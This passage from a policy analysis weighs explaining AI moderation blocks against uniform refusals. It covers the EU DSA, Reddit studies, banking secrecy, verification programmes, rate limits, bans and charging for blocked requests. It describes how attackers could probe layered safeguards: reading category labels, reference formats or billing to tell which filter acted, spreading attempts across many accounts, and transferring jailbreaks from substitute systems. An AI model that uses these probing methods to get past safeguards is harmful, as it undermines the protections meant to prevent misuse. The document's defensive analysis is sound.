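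California's SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, so a company couldn't lawfully give these users the same bare refusal as everyone else. It could still send them the same crisis message whichever safeguard was triggered.

### Have explanations helped?

The EU publishes statements of reasons in a public database. It includes only those from online platforms, not from other hosting services, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

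Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at X. The platforms had only partly followed the database's structure, which didn't always fit what they needed to report.

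The database has made it possible to compare how platforms moderate content and to catch them contradicting themselves. It can't show whether a particular removal was right, because it doesn't include the removed post. It also doesn't show whether users understood the explanation or used it to appeal.

The best evidence that explanations change behaviour comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators can choose whether to explain a removal. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied 32 million posts and found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from automated tools worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for AI services. But moderators may have explained more often to users who seemed willing to learn, which could account for part of the difference.

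In a later study of two large Reddit communities, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024) found that people who saw moderators explain removals to others later posted more than similar users who hadn't. In a private chat with an AI service, no other users would see the explanation.

These studies measured whether people followed the rules afterwards. By that measure, using an explanation to get a request past a filter would also count as an improvement. The Reddit results are good evidence that explanations help people who want to follow the rules, but they don't show how much explanations help people who don't.

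### Which rule, or which detector?

Given what a statement of reasons must contain, a company could apparently satisfy Article 17 with a uniform refusal. For example, it could send this message whichever layer acted: "An automated system withheld an answer because your request appears to seek help breaking into computers, which our usage policy prohibits. You can ask for a review." The message states the restriction, the rule and a way to appeal. Article 17 also requires the company to disclose whether it used automated tools, but not which ones. The message does this without revealing the layer, because the input filter, the model and the output filter are all automated.

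This argument is strong for ordinary cases, but the message won't always be true. The output filter may block an answer because the model produced prohibited content in response to a harmless request. The teacher in Lyon could ask an innocent question about fireworks and be told that she had broken the rules. Vaguer wording, such as "your request or our answer", would avoid accusing her but might not be specific enough for her to contest the decision.

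A filter trained to detect hacking has an obvious rule behind it, but the model itself learns when to refuse from many examples, and it may decline something that no written rule prohibits. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the legal scholar Joan Barata notes that some of an AI chatbot's content policies exist only "at the technical level". If the company cited a rule for such a refusal afterwards, the explanation could be wrong, but if it cited none, the omission would suggest that the model, rather than a filter, had refused.

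The due process objection is that people can't properly contest a decision unless they know the rule, the evidence and how reliable that evidence is. A driver fined for speeding knows the speed limit, but the best defence may be that the camera was faulty.

Houston's public school teachers had this problem when the city's school district evaluated them with a private company's secret formula. They knew the rule, which was that low scores could get them fired, but they had no way to check whether their scores were correct. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go ahead. The constitutional right to due process applies to public bodies and not to private AI companies, but a secret score would have been just as hard to contest at a private school.

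This matters more when the user has more to lose. The teacher in Lyon can rephrase her question or look up fireworks elsewhere, so she probably only needs to know the rule. But if the company closes her account after 20 blocks, she may need to show that 18 came from a filter that misread her chemistry worksheets. Whoever reviews her appeal would then need to know which layer produced each block, even if the teacher never finds out.

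### Banks must keep some reasons secret

The law sometimes forbids an explanation. When a bank suspects money laundering, it has to send the authorities a suspicious activity report, and both EU and US law prohibit it from telling the customer. A customer who found out could move the money or destroy evidence. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and many of the people named in them had presumably done nothing wrong.

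The ban applies only to the report, so banks may still have to explain other matters. A bank that refuses an EU resident a basic payment account must give the specific reason in writing, unless this would conflict with national security, public policy or the rules on money laundering. A customer who receives no reason might guess, perhaps wrongly, that the bank has reported them.

Like a bank not telling customers that it suspects them, uniform refusals keep information from people who could use it to avoid detection. But the law requires the bank to hide its suspicion, while an AI company would be choosing to hide which safeguard blocked a request. The bank also reports its suspicion to an authority that can investigate it. There is usually no such authority when an AI filter blocks a question, and if the company keeps the reason to itself, nobody outside can check whether the block was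 justified.

The comparison fits better when a company is investigating an account for a pattern of misuse. If it told one user that it had noticed several accounts working together on a biological weapon, the group could move to other services. Under Article 18 of the DSA, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities. Unlike banking law, the article doesn't forbid the company from telling the user. And if the company also suspends the account for breaking its terms, Article 17 requires it to give the user a reason.

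## Can a provider explain a block usefully and still slow attackers?

A provider can largely do both, because honest developers need much less feedback than attackers. A developer whose request is blocked usually needs one good explanation and can often wait a day for it. An attacker searching for a way past the safeguards needs feedback after each of hundreds or thousands of attempts. The provider can therefore offer explanations that are hard to collect in bulk. It can also make large numbers of blocked requests hard to sustain, even for someone who knows which layer acted.

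Five designs fall between full disclosure and a bare uniform refusal, and a provider could combine several of them.

| Design | What an attacker learns | What an honest developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Name the policy category but not the layer | Which subject the safeguards detected | A reason, and often a hint about what to change |
| Give a reference number that support staff can look up | Nothing, unless staff answer a question about it | An answer about one particular block, after a wait |
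| Send delayed or aggregate reports | Totals that arrive too late to guide each attempt | A view of recurring problems |
| Give full diagnostics to verified customers | Nothing, unless the attacker passes the checks or takes over an account | The layer, the category and perhaps the text that caused the block |
| Use uniform refusals only for the gravest harms | The layer, except on those subjects | The usual details, except on those subjects |

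### Naming the category without revealing the layer

A category label is usually more useful to an honest user than to an attacker. Someone who asks for help with a dangerous virus already knows the request is about biology, so the label "bio" adds little. The Azure developer learned much more when the filter labelled a harmless French instruction as sexual content, because the label was unexpected.

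Attackers who disguise the subject of a request learn something from the label. If it changes from "bio" to "general_harms", they could infer that the disguise hid the biology but that something else in the request still triggered a safeguard.

A label also reveals the layer if only one layer produces it, as with Anthropic's classifier categories. Labelling the model's refusals from the same list would prevent this only if every layer used each label for the same share of its blocks. Suppose filters cause 70% of a service's blocks and the model causes 30%. The filters use "general harms" for 5% of their blocks, while the model uses it for half of its refusals. Out of 1,000 blocks, 35 from the filters and 150 from the model then carry that label, so an observer who sees it can be 81% sure that the model refused.

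A provider could avoid this by having one separate program choose the label after every block, using only the request. The same request would then get the same label whichever layer had acted. The label would sometimes be wrong, because the model can write something dangerous in reply to a harmless request, and the program would not see the reply.

Longer explanations need more testing than labels do. In the agent experiment by Man and colleagues, one safeguard's explanations seemed to help the attacker and another's made no clear difference.

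### Reference numbers and late reports

Anthropic already advises developers to contact support with the request ID if a classifier keeps treating their prompt as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, even after they reword it. A provider with uniform refusals could do the same for every block. It would store the layer, the category and the filter's scores, and show the user only the request ID.

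The staff time needed for each lookup protects the information by making explanations slow to collect in bulk. If each lookup took five minutes, explaining 330,000 blocks would take 27,500 hours, while a developer with one puzzling block would need only one lookup. Automating the lookups would remove this protection, because an attacker's program could fetch an explanation after every attempt. The numbers issued with blocks would also have to look alike. If the filter and the model used different formats, an attacker could tell from the number which one had blocked the request.

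A weekly report on blocked requests could help developers whose blocks have a common cause. If 380 of last week's 400 blocks involved the same system prompt, the developer would know what to fix. An attacker couldn't use a weekly report to adjust each attempt based on the last one.

Delay alone offers limited protection, however. In the simple model where each of three layers lets through 1 attempt in 100, an attacker could open 300 accounts and test a different version of a request on each. The reports would show which accounts had got past the input filter, and the attacker would probably get past one layer a week and all three in three weeks. The provider could make this harder by rounding the totals and sending reports only to accounts with a lot of ordinary traffic.

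### What verification gets a customer

Anthropic mainly uses verification to block customers less often, and not to explain blocks better. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", and vetted security professionals can get models with fewer blocking classifiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

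| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

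The analyst who found a suspicious script on a company laptop would probably qualify for Defense Access. An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation provides its registration details and confirms that it follows security practices such as replacing its API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access no longer allows long-lived keys. The rules on keys matter because someone with a stolen key could otherwise use the owner's verified status.

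Anthropic warns that approved users may still have permitted work refused or blocked. It suggests checking that an administrator has turned the access on, that the user is in the right workspace and that the work falls within the tier. If all three are in order, the safeguard may have made a mistake. Full diagnostics would be especially useful here because they would immediately show which cause applies, and Anthropic already knows who the customer is. Leaked diagnostics would be only a partial guide to the public service, because the programme changes the cyber safeguards on these accounts.

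A verified company could still pass its access on to strangers, so Anthropic requires separate approval for any service or product the company offers its customers. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let those customers prompt the model directly.

A scheme like this can leave honest developers without a way to apply. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a developer of security apps complained that most prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 were blocked. Anthropic had referred the developer to Cursor for an application form, but the developer couldn't find one. Cursor replied that it was working on the feature and would offer it to enterprise teams first. Anthropic now lists two of the three tiers for third-party platforms, but customers still have to apply through the platform.

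Anthropic runs a similar programme for life sciences organisations. But verifying who people are doesn't show what they intend to do. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). The cyber programme therefore requires most members to let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse after approving them.

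### Uniform refusals for the gravest harms only

A provider could use uniform refusals for biological weapons, where a single success might be catastrophic, and fully explain blocks in every other category. Anthropic measures few false positives in its "bio" category, so fewer honest users would lose an explanation there than in cybersecurity. A provider should still explain "reasoning_extraction" blocks, even though Anthropic measures few false positives there too, because the harm is less serious and honest developers who trigger them need to know that their prompt caused the block.

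The bare refusal would reveal that the request touched one of the most serious subjects. The attacker would learn little from this, since they chose the subject.

The same filters may cover both grave and ordinary subjects, which is a harder problem. An attacker could practise on a less serious subject, where the service still reveals which layer blocked the request, and then try the same approach on a pathogen. The attacks that the UK AI Security Institute developed worked on questions it hadn't used while developing them, so an attack can carry over to new questions, at least within biology. To prevent this, the provider would need separate filters for the gravest subjects, or uniform refusals on neighbouring subjects too. Either would add cost, and extending uniform refusals would take explanations away from a larger number of honest users.

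### Limits, monitoring and bans

Some measures make probing harder even when the attacker knows which layer blocked a request. The simplest is a rate limit, and Anthropic counts blocked requests toward its limits. But providers set these limits high enough for busy commercial products. At 1,000 requests a minute, an attack of 660,000 queries, like the institute's against Claude, would take 11 hours.

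Limiting *blocked* requests would slow an attacker far more. If half of those queries were blocked and the service allowed each account 50 blocks a day, the attack would take 18 years on one account.

The same limit would also catch large honest customers. A product that sends a million requests a day and has 0.05% of them blocked gets 500 blocks a day, so a provider has to look at the share of requests blocked as well as the number. At the same rate, a small developer who sends 1,000 requests would get half a block on average. If blocks were independent, the chance of ten or more would be about 1 in 6 billion. In practice they cluster, because one file can cause a block on every retry. Ten blocks are therefore a good reason to review the account, but not to ban it automatically.

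An attacker can also hide among the customers of a large product. Developers can make this harder by identifying their customers to Anthropic, although according to Anthropic's *User Profiles*, Anthropic doesn't verify the information they report. A developer can also send a customer a link to Anthropic's verification site. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered to notify developers automatically when it restricts or bans one of their customers. This gives the developer a useful warning while giving an attacker much less feedback than an explanation of each block would.

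If the attacker spreads the work over many accounts, the provider has to compare traffic across them. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* recommends this kind of monitoring after describing an attack that got past Claude's and GPT-5's filters. The institute expects that improving the filters alone may not be enough, because the attack can keep searching for new gaps. But the search produces thousands of blocked requests, which a system that looks at many exchanges together can detect. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed measures against this attack, though the institute doesn't report how well they work.

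This kind of monitoring depends on keeping records of what people send. Anthropic requires customers to accept 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.2, unless it has expressly agreed to an exception. A law firm or hospital may object more strongly to data retention than to a vague refusal.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million account bans from January to June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. The totals include every kind of violation, even use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how many people were probing safeguards. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. That is a minimum for the number of wrong bans, since some people with a good case may never have appealed.

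A ban matters more if the person can't easily open another account. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic makes some users verify a government ID through an outside company, Persona. The checks can appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine safety measures. They were unpopular when they began in April 2026, and one user quoted by Business Today (2026) accused Anthropic of "making unexplainable decisions". Requiring ID from everyone who asks about cleaning products would drive away many honest users. Requiring it only after repeated blocks, or before giving access to risky capabilities, would affect far fewer of them.

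### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic changed its policy on charging for blocked requests twice in 2026. Until June, developers apparently paid for the text of a request even if the service blocked it before the model had written anything. That month, Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026) announced that developers would no longer pay in such cases. On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Bricken and colleagues wrote that the change already covered all production models. Developers still paid if a classifier stopped an answer partway through.

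Free blocks also let attackers fail without paying. On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging the model's normal price for requests blocked before any output, but only in the three categories with few false positives, which include "bio". Anthropic says the charge is meant to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". Blocks in other categories, such as "cyber", and blocks with no category remain free if they come before any output. Anthropic says the list of charged categories may change as it continues to measure false positives.

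The effect on a large attack depends on the length of the requests. The table shows how much the September change adds to the cost of a 660,000-query campaign if the "bio" classifier blocks every query before any output. In November 2026, a million input tokens cost $4 on Claude Opus 5.5 and $8 on Claude Fable 5.2.

| Tokens per request | Added cost on Opus 5.5 | Added cost on Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
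| 200 | $528 | $1,056 |
| 500 | $1,320 | $2,640 |
| 2,000 | $5,280 | $10,560 |

If the classifier blocked only half the queries, the added cost would be halved, since the attacker would have paid for the other half anyway. The same campaign against the "cyber" classifier would cost nothing extra.

These amounts might deter a hobbyist, but not a well-funded group. The institute's research took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce its attack, even with help. The researchers' salaries for that time would far exceed the charges. The $330 attack on Claude also took place when Anthropic apparently still charged for blocks.

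Charging by length can also make each block more expensive for honest users than for attackers. If a classifier blocks an agent's next step after a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the developer pays up to 80 cents on Fable 5.2, as much as an attacker pays for 200 requests of 500 tokens. Discounts for text that the service has already processed would reduce that cost. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the credit for retrying on another model doesn't refund the blocked request, and a developer who writes their own retry has to claim the credit within five minutes.

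A fee per block would target repeated probing more precisely. If a service allowed 100 free blocks a month and charged 10 cents for each one after that, an attacker who triggered 330,000 blocks on a single account would pay about $33,000, while most honest developers would pay nothing. The provider would have to increase the free allowance as a customer's legitimate traffic grew, and stop attackers from collecting free blocks on thousands of new accounts.

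### Replacing uniform refusals or adding to them

In the simple model with three equal layers, an attacker needs about 300 attempts if the blocking layer is visible and 1,000,000 if it is hidden. The table applies three measures to both cases, counting every attempt as blocked. It assumes that each request is 500 tokens at the Fable 5.2 price and that an attacker can buy a new account for $20.

| Measure | Layer visible | Layer hidden |
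|---|---|---|
| Charge for each blocked request | $1.20 | $4,000 |
| Limit of 50 blocks a day, one account | 6 days | 55 years |
| Ban after 50 blocks, $20 for each new account | $120 | $400,000 |

None of these measures can replace a uniform refusal against an attacker who needs only 300 attempts, because a $1.20 charge is trivial and six accounts are easy to get. Uniform refusals would make the burden of each measure on the attacker more than 3,000 times as great, so in this case the two approaches work best together.

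Bans and monitoring can replace uniform refusals when an attack needs very many attempts even if the attacker can see which layer blocked each request. If each account is banned after 50 blocks, an attack that triggers 330,000 blocks would use up 6,600 accounts, which would cost $132,000 at the same assumed price of $20 per account. The institute's attack was of this kind, and hiding the layer might have added little because only the classifiers were still blocking it. The provider could keep explaining blocks to everyone else.

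Account limits can also make up for flaws in a uniform refusal. In the earlier timing example, an attacker needed about 30,000 queries against a service that held every block for three seconds. With a limit of 50 blocks per account, those queries would use up 600 accounts instead of 6.

Charging for blocks in only some categories would weaken uniform refusals, because an attacker could use the bill to narrow down the category even if the reply didn't name it. To hide the category too, a provider would have to charge the same for every block, including the many false positives in cybersecurity.

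An attacker who practises on a substitute system avoids most of these measures, because the provider never sees the failed attempts. McKenzie and colleagues' transfer attack needed at most 40 tries per harmful request on the real service, which would cost 16 cents if a classifier blocked them all. So few tries give monitoring little evidence of an attack. A limit of ten blocks could stop the attack early, but it would also stop an analyst who had reworded the same honest question ten times. A provider would need to have someone read the requests before closing an account after so few blocks.
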